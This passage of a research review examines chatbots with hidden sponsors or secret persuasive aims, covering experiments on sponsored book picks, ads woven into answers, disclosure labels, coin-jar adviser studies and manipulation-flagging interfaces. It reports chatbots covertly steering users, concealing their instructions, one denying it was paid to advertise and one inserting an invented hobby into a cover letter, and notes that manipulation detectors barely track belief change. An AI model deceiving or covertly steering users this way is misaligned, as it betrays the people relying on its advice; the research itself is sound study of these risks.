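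However, participants' conviction is a poor guide to whether the book suited them, because they chose between keeping it and taking a dollar minutes after reading the sales pitch and before reading any of the book. A pitch that made a mediocre match sound wonderful would have raised the share who kept it. The test is also crude, because nearly two-thirds of people took the dollar even though the average title cost $7.40. The test detects a loss in the book's value to the reader only when the loss pushes that value below a dollar.

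The comparison also leaves out what an honest adviser could have achieved. If a chatbot can make people value a randomly chosen book at least as much as one they picked themselves, a chatbot that put the same effort into finding the best match might have found one they valued more than either. Steered users miss that benefit without knowing it. Participants did not pay for the books, so the experiment could not measure the most obvious harm from a sponsor, an inflated price.

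People rated their experience with the persuading chatbot and the plain one equally, at 4.16 on a five-point scale. This supports the earlier suggestion that users' satisfaction tells them little about whether they are being steered. A company that watched only these ratings could not tell that one of the chatbots was serving someone else's interests.

Some participants did object once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone reconsider the swap. Of the roughly 152 users of the persuading chatbot who had kept their books, 26 took the dollar instead, while 5 others switched from the dollar to the book. On the search page, 10 of about 133 gave up their books and 5 others switched to the book. The decline in people keeping their books was about as large in the group with labels as in the other persuasion groups, even though the group with labels had known from the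 start that the chatbot would promote some books.

The result for labels is less certain than the others because it comes from comparing two separate studies. The search page, the plain chatbot and the persuading chatbot were tested from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the groups with labels and with hidden intent took part from 9 to 11 February. The researchers therefore did not randomly assign participants to see the same persuasion with or without labels. The two samples were probably similar because they were recruited in the same way, but OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, and news of this could have made the later participants warier.

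The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so labels may have prevented a quarter of the sponsored choices or none at all. What the experiment does show is that most people still chose a sponsored book with the label in front of them. (Other researchers have tested disclosure in different forms.)

### Ads in everyday answers

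People who ask a chatbot for a meal plan or a short story have less reason than shoppers to expect that somebody is trying to sell them something. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied ads in this setting in *GenAI Advertising*, using the ad-inserting chatbot they later presented in *Ads that Talk Back*. For about half an hour, 179 Americans used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The recruitment notice described the study as being about the chatbot's personality.

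The chatbot put ads in its answers for two-thirds of the participants. It assigned each request a topic, inferred the user's interests and personality from the conversation, and picked one of ten products for that topic at random. It then mentioned the product in its reply where it was relevant. The average conversation contained almost eight such mentions. Half of the participants who were shown ads also saw a small blue "Sponsored" link below any answer that contained one. Each version of the chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5.

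People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. Some apparently mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". The ads did not raise ratings in the same way with GPT-3.5, which inserted them more clumsily and often continued after users objected.

People may have rated the answers with ads higher because they over-trusted them, or because a named product and a link made the answers more useful. A separate automated test, with GPT-4o as the judge, scored answers with ads lower than answers without them in every category. This suggests that the ads made the answers worse even though people liked them more, but the test used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and different tasks. The experiment also had only about 30 people in each group.

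Between 67% and 88% of participants who received ads, depending on the group, said the chatbot had mentioned brands, but many did not conclude that anyone had paid for this. One participant thought it had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

Of the people shown the "Sponsored" link, 49% did not notice it. The paper's introduction says that these people noticed no ads at all, but the question they answered was about the link, not ads in general. A presentation of *Ads that Talk Back* gives almost the same result, with 51.7% noticing the disclosure. Hardly anyone clicked the link for an explanation.

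Users more often raised the ads with the chatbot. About 18 asked about them or told it to leave them out. One person asked whether it was paid to advertise and reported that it said no. Asking the chatbot is a natural response to suspicion, but here the answer came from the same system that was inserting the ads.

Opinions became much harsher once the questionnaire turned to advertising. Participants called ads in chatbot answers manipulative and intrusive, and some who discovered the label felt angry and tricked. Much of this was a reaction to the idea of such ads, because participants whose chatbot had shown none were also mostly critical. The harsher opinions show that people cared about a fact they had missed, but their earlier ratings were not necessarily wrong. A useful answer remained useful after they learned about the sponsor, and rejecting it for that reason alone could mean trusting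 it too little.

At least one ad was clearly harmful. A participant who seems to have been a teacher asked for help with a cover letter, and the chatbot added an enthusiastic passage about making classroom materials with Canva, a design service. Tang and colleagues think the chatbot probably embellished the letter to fit the ad in. The participant caught it, but someone in a hurry might have sent the letter to an employer with the invented hobby still in it.

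### Hidden aims beyond selling

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-4o chatbot one of five kinds of secret aim. It could try to make users depend on it, put productivity above their well-being, weaken their control over personal data, sell to them, or shape their opinions. Each aim had a harmful version and a benevolent counterpart.

The 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. They rated it again after five to ten exchanges with the chatbot. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant with no secret aim. In the other groups, the chatbot could use tactics such as flattery, fear or appeals to what other people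 do, and for some users it also adapted its arguments to their personality and values.

Ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, but this figure overstates the effect of hidden aims because it counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to the neutral assistant. The median change was close to zero once direction was counted. A better measure is the odds of moving toward the harmful belief, which were about twice as high for people whose chatbot had a harmful aim. If 40% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds would raise the share to 57%. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash found shifts of about the same size, but nobody checked whether they lasted beyond the session.

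Shen and colleagues also ran several existing manipulation detectors on all the conversations to test whether they could predict how far people's beliefs moved. The scores for deception, unfairness and manipulative tactics had almost no correlation with the size of the change, ranging from −0.05 to 0.04. Only a general rating of persuasiveness did better, at 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Detectors may therefore flag obvious flattery that has no effect and miss a mild suggestion that changes a user's mind.

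This finding concerns software, not users, and it does not show that manipulation is undetectable. The detectors looked for manipulative tactics, but a good argument can also change beliefs. Models that the researchers asked directly to predict each person's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. However, these models were also given the person's first rating, which improves predictions by itself because someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up. A warning system that counts manipulative phrases could therefore warn people about harmless conversations and miss influential ones.

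The study provides little evidence about what users noticed. Participants rated how manipulative they had found the chatbot, but the paper does not report their answers. Two trained raters also read a sample of 17 conversations and scored how far the chatbot had pursued a hidden incentive on a five-point scale. The chatbots with secret aims averaged 4.5 and the neutral ones 1.4, and the two sets of scores barely overlapped.

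The raters had instructions to look for hidden aims, and the sample was tiny. Still, their success fits the finding that readers who suspected the book chatbot could usually name the books it was promoting. At least when a model follows blunt instructions to persuade, the conversation often contains enough evidence for people to detect the hidden aim if they look for it. Ordinary users mostly don't, and whether they start may depend on who they think the chatbot works for.

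### Whom people think a chatbot serves

There is little direct evidence on whether users can detect a hidden sponsor. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, one participant compared the chatbot to a library or a school, places where people do not expect a sales pitch. Others attributed the brands they saw to the chatbot's training or the products' popularity, not to a sponsor.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) suggests another obstacle. The researchers watched 20 students at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. When Copilot did not return what they wanted, participants frequently blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt. A user who thinks this way will reword the question after a slanted answer and is unlikely to wonder who paid for the answer.

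Citations made participants trust Copilot's answers more, even though they didn't feel a need to check them. Those who did check often consulted the same sources as Copilot. This can reveal an invented fact but not a biased selection of sources, which is the more likely fault in a sponsored answer.

People can learn to expect commercial influence. Earlier research reviewed by Seymour and colleagues found that users saw commercial interests as one of the influences on search results. Chatbot users may come to see answers the same way now that ChatGPT shows ads to so many of them. Or they could conclude that advertising is confined to the labelled boxes and doesn't affect the answer itself. The experiments with books and everyday answers cannot show which conclusion users will draw, because their participants had little or no experience of ads in ChatGPT.

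## The view that disclosure lets users protect themselves

If people miss a hidden sponsor mainly because they don't suspect one, an obvious remedy is to tell them about it. Supporters of disclosure argue that adults who know what an adviser stands to gain can decide for themselves how much to trust the advice.

This view draws on the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the model, as summarised in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic behind it. A traveller who likes the sound of a hotel may reconsider after learning that the chatbot earns a commission on it. A warning can also prompt people to look for flaws in what they hear.

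Disclosure also lets companies keep using ads to pay for free chatbots, and users who want the sponsor's product can still buy it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that writes the answer first and then inserts ads between its sentences, so that the company can check each ad beforehand and mark it. One of the researchers works for Alibaba's shopping business. In their survey of 48 people, 65% found ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% found them acceptable. Respondents' most common worries were about trust and objectivity, including hidden ads. Xu and colleagues conclude that users will tolerate only clearly disclosed ads, but the sample is too small to show how many would tolerate even those.

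### What a notice has to achieve

A notice protects users only if they see it, understand it, connect it to the advice and discount the advice by the right amount. Many people fail at the early steps. About half of those shown Tang and colleagues' "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and 60% of the readers whom Salvi and colleagues warned about promoted books reported no bias. If 80% of the users who reached each step completed it, only 41% would complete all four.

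Discounting advice by the right amount may be the hardest step, because a notice about a commission reveals a reason for bias but not its size. Cain's dissertation on disclosure by human advisers, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, points out that clients would need to know how tempting an adviser finds the money and how seriously the adviser takes professional norms. A chatbot's user would need to know its instructions or what its training rewarded.

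Even a blunt warning may not help people correct for a bias. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States, with a chance to win $100 for accuracy. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers up or down, and others read that the numbers were random. The students' answers shifted toward the suggestions whatever they had been told.

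Disclosure has one advantage over a general warning because it can appear only where there is a hidden incentive. In the earlier example of a hundred assistants, lowering trust in all of them from 80% to 60% raised the mean error from 16 points to 28. If a notice appears only on the twenty steered assistants and lowers trust only in them to 60%, the mean error falls to 12. Accurate notices can therefore help users tell assistants apart, while boilerplate about possible commissions on every chatbot could do harm. Neither kind of notice helps a guest work out whether a sponsored hotel is the best one.

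### Naming the chatbot's aim

The best evidence for disclosure comes from an experiment on political persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom in July 2026 and chose 60 policies on which chatbots had strongly changed opinions in an earlier study. Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again.

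The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and contacted participants on behalf of a campaign for the policy. It had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that aim. A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card that carried the European Union's "AI generated" badge and explained that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person.

The remaining participants saw the same card with a highlighted addition, "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The addition named the position the chatbot would defend and disclosed that it had instructions to hide its aim. It also quoted the first part of those instructions and listed the means of persuasion, such as data and expert opinions. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

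| Notice | Average shift toward the policy, in points | Remembered the notice | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| AI label and persuasive aim | 6.3 | 79.1% | 15.5% |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone given the label noticed it, but 98% of those without it also knew they were talking to an AI. This result raises doubts about the EU AI Act's requirement, in force since 2 August 2026, that providers tell users they are talking to an AI.

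Disclosing the aim roughly halved the chatbot's influence, reducing it by an estimated 6.8 points compared with no notice (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies. Participants who knew the aim wrote slightly more messages, so the reduction was not simply a result of their cutting the conversation short. They also reported more counterarguing, found the chatbot more manipulative and rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but were not reliably angrier. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing after the change in opinion, so they cannot show that it caused the resistance.

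Half of the chatbot's influence remained, partly because a fifth of participants did not remember the disclosure. Among those who remembered it, the researchers estimate that disclosure reduced the shift by 8.6 points. If these people would otherwise have shifted as much as everyone else, the chatbot still moved them by about 4.5 points.

It is hard to say whether that is too much, because good arguments should change minds and the policies had no correct answer. In the earlier study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of GPT-4o's factual claims were accurate with this persuasion prompt, compared with 78% under other prompts. If GPT-5.6 Terra was similar, participants had good reason to be wary, but they may also have dismissed true information. Everyone talked to the same persuasive chatbot, so the experiment shows that the disclosure made people more resistant to it, but not that they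 got better at telling its sound claims from its weak ones.

The disclosure also damaged the campaign's reputation. Participants found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, with each rating shifting by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments with useful information to spread could suffer the same damage. A commercial sponsor would have a reason to word its notice as weakly as the rules allow. The effect on users may also fade as they get used to such notices, which the study could not test with one short conversation.

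### Why "Sponsored" labels did less

Salvi and colleagues' labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book only from 61.2% to 55.5%. The difference from the political experiment may arise because a "Sponsored" label describes the product, whereas the card in that experiment stated the chatbot's aim. People who know that a publisher paid for a book's place in the list can still think the chatbot describes the book fairly, but they would find it hard to think a chatbot is fair when they know it was instructed to change their minds.

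A product label also discloses only part of the steering. In the book experiment, the tactic that best predicted success was adding caveats about the *other* books, which carried no label. A reader who discounted everything said about the sponsored book would still have thought the others were worse than they were.

However, readers in that experiment had also learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, so they knew something about its aim. The political card also quoted the instructions and exposed an attempt at concealment, which may have offended people more than the persuasion did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested these elements together, so they cannot separate their effects. Their participants could also rely on their own political views, whereas the readers had agreed not to look up the books.

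The difference between the two results may also be smaller than it seems. The labels removed about a sixth of the extra sponsored choices that persuasion had produced, but the confidence interval extends to 44%. Disclosing the political chatbot's aim removed 54% of its influence, with a range of roughly 35% to 73%. Both results are therefore compatible with a notice that removes about 40% of a chatbot's influence, although the best estimates differ by a factor of three.

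In some settings, a disclosure can even make the source seem more knowledgeable. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take short, conspicuous disclosures as a sign of expertise in blogs, where other content competes for their attention. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants similarly mistook advertisers' links for references.

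### Where readers want a labelled ad

Labels may do some good even if readers don't discount the advice, because they change where people want ads to appear. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 258 chatbot conversations, each with a fixed answer and a matching ad, and placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared these versions two at a time. In half of the comparisons both ads were labeled "Sponsored", and in the rest neither was.

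The researchers turned the choices into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 would mean no preference. Leaving aside ties and the order in which people saw the versions, the chance that a reader prefers position A to position B is:

score of A / (score of A + score of B)

| Position of the ad | Overall preference without a label | Overall preference with a label |
|---|---|---|
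| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

Readers preferred an ad late in the answer to one after it 56% of the time when the ads were unlabelled, but only 41% of the time when they were labelled. Readers apparently like an ad to blend in when they don't know it is one, so a company that followed their preferences without labelling its ads would end up hiding them. The position after the answer also scored highest when people were asked which ad they would rather click, with or without a label. Labelling therefore gives readers and advertisers a shared interest in placing ads after the answer, separate from the advice.

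These are stated preferences about layout. Ai and colleagues did not ask people to choose between labelled and unlabelled ads, or observe whether they followed recommendations. The chatbot's answers also did not steer users. A company could put a labelled ad in the place users prefer and still slant the text above it.

### Disclosing a method that users cannot see

Wei and colleagues had 24 people at an Australian university wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size and instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants did not learn that the chatbot could read these signals until after the second conversation.

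Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Ratings dropped by an estimated 1.6 points at the disclosure, and the gap between the two versions shrank to 0.33, too small to distinguish from zero. But opinions moved toward the chatbot about as much after the disclosure as before it. Over the whole session, opinions moved toward the chatbot in 25 of the 47 conversations where it had the data and 12 of the 46 where it didn't.

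After the disclosure, people rated the arguments lower but did not clearly resist them more. One participant knew about the sensing but said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Everyone already knew that the chatbot was arguing against them, so the notice revealed only its method. That might explain why opinions kept moving in this study but moved less in the political experiment. The evidence is weak because the study was tiny and the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could have lowered the ratings. Still, a researcher who looked only at the ratings would have thought the notice protected people.

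### The coin jars

The main objection to disclosure comes from research on human advisers. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could leave listeners worse off, because advisers exaggerated more and listeners didn't discount the advice enough. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in detail.

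The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, and the task was to estimate the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. All estimators and one group of advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. The other two groups of advisers earned more when it was too high. For one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid.

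| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's answer | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
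| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. It raised their suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' answers grew by only about $2.50. As a result, the estimators made larger errors. They also seem to have earned less, although the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

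Estimators who saw the disclosure gave an average answer of $18.14, close to the jars' average value of $18.16, but they made the largest errors on individual jars. Their average was accurate partly because people tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice pulled it toward the truth. Some estimators discounted the advice too much and others too little, because they couldn't tell from the note how much to discount it.

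A second experiment avoided the problem of undervalued coins. Another 261 people estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, keeping the same partner throughout, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which improved their estimates, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

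Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the exaggeration, which they examined in later experiments (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*). Advisers may exaggerate strategically, because they expect listeners to discount what they hear. They may also feel morally licensed to do so, because the listener has had fair warning.

### Later evidence on human advisers

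The effect on advisers has held up better than the effect on listeners. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records that Sunita Sah successfully repeated the 2011 study in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure, but she found little or no evidence that disclosure affected listeners, including by making them less accurate.

Even the effect on advisers depends on the setting. Sah (2019) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increase it when they think the norm is to look after themselves. Disclosure seems to remind advisers of whichever norm applies.

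Listeners may also follow advice they no longer trust. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports that disclosure lowered trust but also made people worry that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. Users probably feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, though people in the older experiments were polite even to desktop computers. Disclosure does not always lead experts to discount what they read, though they might find this easier than other people do. *The impact of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which showing a medical journal's reviewers the authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on how they rated the papers.

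Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, argues that disclosure can help or harm depending on what people would rely on instead of the advice. He repeated the coin experiment online, using the average suggestions from 2005 as the advice. People's estimates of the jars' value differed from those of unbiased advisers by $4.85 when the advice was biased but the bias was undisclosed, and by $6.49 when it was disclosed. The advice given with disclosure was also more inflated, so this difference does not show that disclosure itself did harm. But people without any adviser erred by $11.65 from the true values, so ignoring biased advice could lead to larger errors than following it.

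Robertson therefore expects disclosure to help most when the adviser knows little more than the listener. He also found that disclosure may hurt people when an adviser has a conflict of interest but gives unbiased advice anyway, because they discount the advice too much, as users might with a suitable hotel that is sponsored. Disclosure improved people's estimates when they could also turn to an unbiased adviser. Asking a second chatbot costs far less than asking a second surgeon, although the second chatbot may also have a sponsor.

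Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, answer the more favourable experiments in general by arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The political chatbot's card came close to this, since it quoted the order to persuade and revealed the order to conceal. Such clarity can be realistic for chatbots, however, because an operator's instructions, unlike a doctor's motives, already exist in writing. But operators have little reason to publish them, and when a bias comes from training, there are no instructions to quote.

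### Would a chatbot exaggerate too?

There is no good reason to think that a language model feels licensed to mislead people who have been warned. In the political experiment, the model could not have reacted to the warning, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never told it which notice the participant had seen. Their result shows how users respond to disclosure when the adviser's behaviour stays the same, whereas human advisers changed their behaviour.

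A deployed chatbot may be told about the notice in the operator's system prompt or by the user. A model trained on human writing might then push the sale harder, as people do, or answer more candidly. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same sales instructions, with and without a statement that the user has read a warning, and comparing the answers.

Exaggeration could also return even if the model has no information about the label. If a label reduces sales, the operator can write stronger instructions, or test several versions of the chatbot and keep the one that sells most despite the label. Either would have the same result as an adviser's strategic exaggeration. The people making these decisions could also feel morally licensed to do so because users have been warned.

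Disclosure could also push companies to avoid conflicts of interest. Medical Xpress (2014), reporting on experiments with conflicted advisers, quotes the argument that being able to declare no conflicts can signal integrity and bring a competitive advantage. Anthropic advertises Claude as free of ads, which suggests that at least one chatbot company agrees. If an adviser gives up a conflict so that it has nothing to declare, this protects even users who never read disclosures.

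## Interface designs that aim to correct trust

Disclosure depends on a company admitting a hidden incentive, and even a candid notice doesn't show users which parts of an answer to doubt. Designers have therefore tried to correct trust through the interface, by marking suspicious phrases, showing the model's confidence, linking to sources or making the chatbot sound less human. Users can also act on their own, by running software that detects ads or by asking better questions.

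Any of these designs might just make people more sceptical of everything. A useful design lowers trust in bad advice while mostly preserving trust in good advice. Testing whether a design does this when incentives are hidden requires honest chatbots as well as steered ones. Researchers have often compared right answers with wrong ones, but the main interface experiment on steered chatbots included no honest ones.

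### Marking manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM, which marks manipulation during a conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appears under every reply that contains a manipulative tactic.

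When the user clicks a tagged reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic (one of 17, such as flattery), how it may affect the reader and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows the share of replies that used a tactic and what a healthier assistant would have done. It stays collapsed in a corner until the user opens it. An earlier version kept the details in a permanent panel beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel, and some found it overwhelming.

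The main experiment had 488 participants, all in the United States, who first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each then picked a topic from among those they believed least and were least sure about, and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with a chatbot adapted from Shen and colleagues' harmful agents. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer participants, for example by nudging those who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. DISARM marked the chatbot's replies for 238 participants, and the other 250 used an ordinary chat window.

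Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's hidden aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for differences between topics, the estimated reduction was 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The 78% figure makes the effect sound more uniform than it was. Individual beliefs moved a great deal in both groups, and the difference between the groups was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Where the average shift was near zero, some participants must have moved toward the hidden aim while others moved away from it.

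DISARM lowered people's belief that the chatbot had good intentions (d = −0.84) more than it lowered their intention to act on its advice (d = −0.52). On a seven-point scale, agreement that the chatbot had good intentions averaged 5.02 without DISARM and 3.51 with it. The chatbot had a harmful aim, so the 5.02 average shows clear over-trust. The interface had just warned participants about manipulation, so they may partly have been repeating that warning when they rated the chatbot's intentions lower. Intention to act is closer to reliance, but the experiment did not observe whether participants later acted on the advice.

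In the DISARM group, 40.5% of messages went along with the chatbot, 28.4% argued with what it said and only 4.6% challenged its motives. These figures include messages that people sent before the first notice appeared, perhaps a third of the total, so they probably understate how much people resisted after it.

### Honest chatbots and realistic detectors

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether DISARM would also reduce trust in an honest one. Smith and colleagues tested the tags, explanations and summary as a package, and the opening notice may have caused much of the effect. A general notice that a chatbot could be manipulative might reduce trust in an honest chatbot just as much.

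After everyone had learned the chatbot's real aim, both groups thought less of AI assistants in general than they had at the start. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM (d = −0.32). The drop could be a healthy correction, or it could lead people to trust honest assistants less than they deserve.

Even accurate tags could have this drawback, because they mark manipulative tactics, which can also accompany good advice. Shen and colleagues' benevolent agents could use flattery or fear, and DISARM would presumably tag those replies too. Testing DISARM on benevolent agents and on a neutral assistant would show how the tags affect users' responses to good advice.

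The tags were also unrealistically reliable. DISARM took them from a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming any tactic it would use and the aim the tactic would serve. A sponsor would be unlikely to share such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tested a more realistic detector, a language model given only the text of the conversation, and compared its labels with the labels that two people gave to 100 replies. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49 between the two people, and 0.01 to 0.11 between the model and the people.

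A much better detector than this could still fail to help. Suppose one flagged 80% of the steered assistants in the earlier example of a hundred assistants and 20% of the honest ones, and each flag lowered a user's trust from 80% to 60%. The mean error would be 16 points, the same as with no flags. Because there are four times as many honest assistants, the detector would flag equal numbers of honest and steered ones, and the false alarms would cancel the gains.

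### Showing how sure the model is

Most other designs are meant to catch errors. Researchers have tested statements of uncertainty, source links, prompts that ask users to decide first and general disclaimers against wrong or unreliable answers, but none of the experiments described here tested them against a hidden incentive.

People rely more on a chatbot's answers when it sounds sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, and that an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang then tested more detailed displays.

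The study's 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a model that was right on four and wrong on four. Some saw no measure of the model's uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap, in points |
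|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| For the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| For each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

The gap is a simple measure of discrimination, and no display reliably changed it. The displays also didn't increase the share of questions that people answered correctly, which was 66% with no uncertainty shown and 62% to 65% with the displays. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often overall. Showing scores for each step made people check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%, perhaps because they felt that somebody had already checked the answer.

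Inaccurate confidence scores may explain part of this failure. Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own estimates without selecting the accurate ones, and models are often confident when they are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had better results when they selected answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

A sponsor could also exploit the way a chatbot expresses uncertainty. A hotel chatbot could sound certain about the sponsor's hotel and hesitant about competing hotels, much as the book chatbot added caveats to the unsponsored titles.

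### Links and explanations

Source links do better on the test, at least for errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with three links, an explanation, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap, in points |
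|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Some gaps are negative, probably because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the chatbot's wrong answers often matched what participants already thought. Adding links improved the gap by 16 points when the answer had no explanation and by about 8 points when it had one. Explanations without links raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

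Even with links, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and they opened a link only about a quarter of the time. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages even when the chatbot's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one could find the mistake. But a sponsored chatbot's links could all be accurate and still favour the sponsor's hotel.

Citations may reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. They also trusted answers with accurate citations more than answers with random ones, which suggests that some participants noticed the difference. Those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less.

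Showing users more detailed evidence can lower their trust without changing their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an answer about academic research to its evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the model less with this display, but there was no significant difference in how much they relied on it for a writing task.

A shopping assistant could instead explain how it ranked the products, which is more relevant to sponsorship. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) studied a laptop adviser in which a fixed formula ranks the laptops and the language model only writes the descriptions. A "Why this ranking?" button shows how well each laptop matches the user's requirements. If a company published such a formula, outsiders could check it for favouritism, but they could not check the catalogue it draws on.

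But the explanation caused the study's most serious usability problem. It expressed mismatches as penalties, and four of the seven participants had trouble interpreting it. One asked why the price penalty was 34%. Two participants also said a commercial adviser might steer them toward more expensive laptops, so a company can't assume that an explanation will remove that concern.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

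An interface can also make users commit to an answer before the chatbot gives its own. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such prompts, calling them "cognitive forcing functions". According to the review in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), they can reduce over-reliance, but their effects vary between tasks and users.

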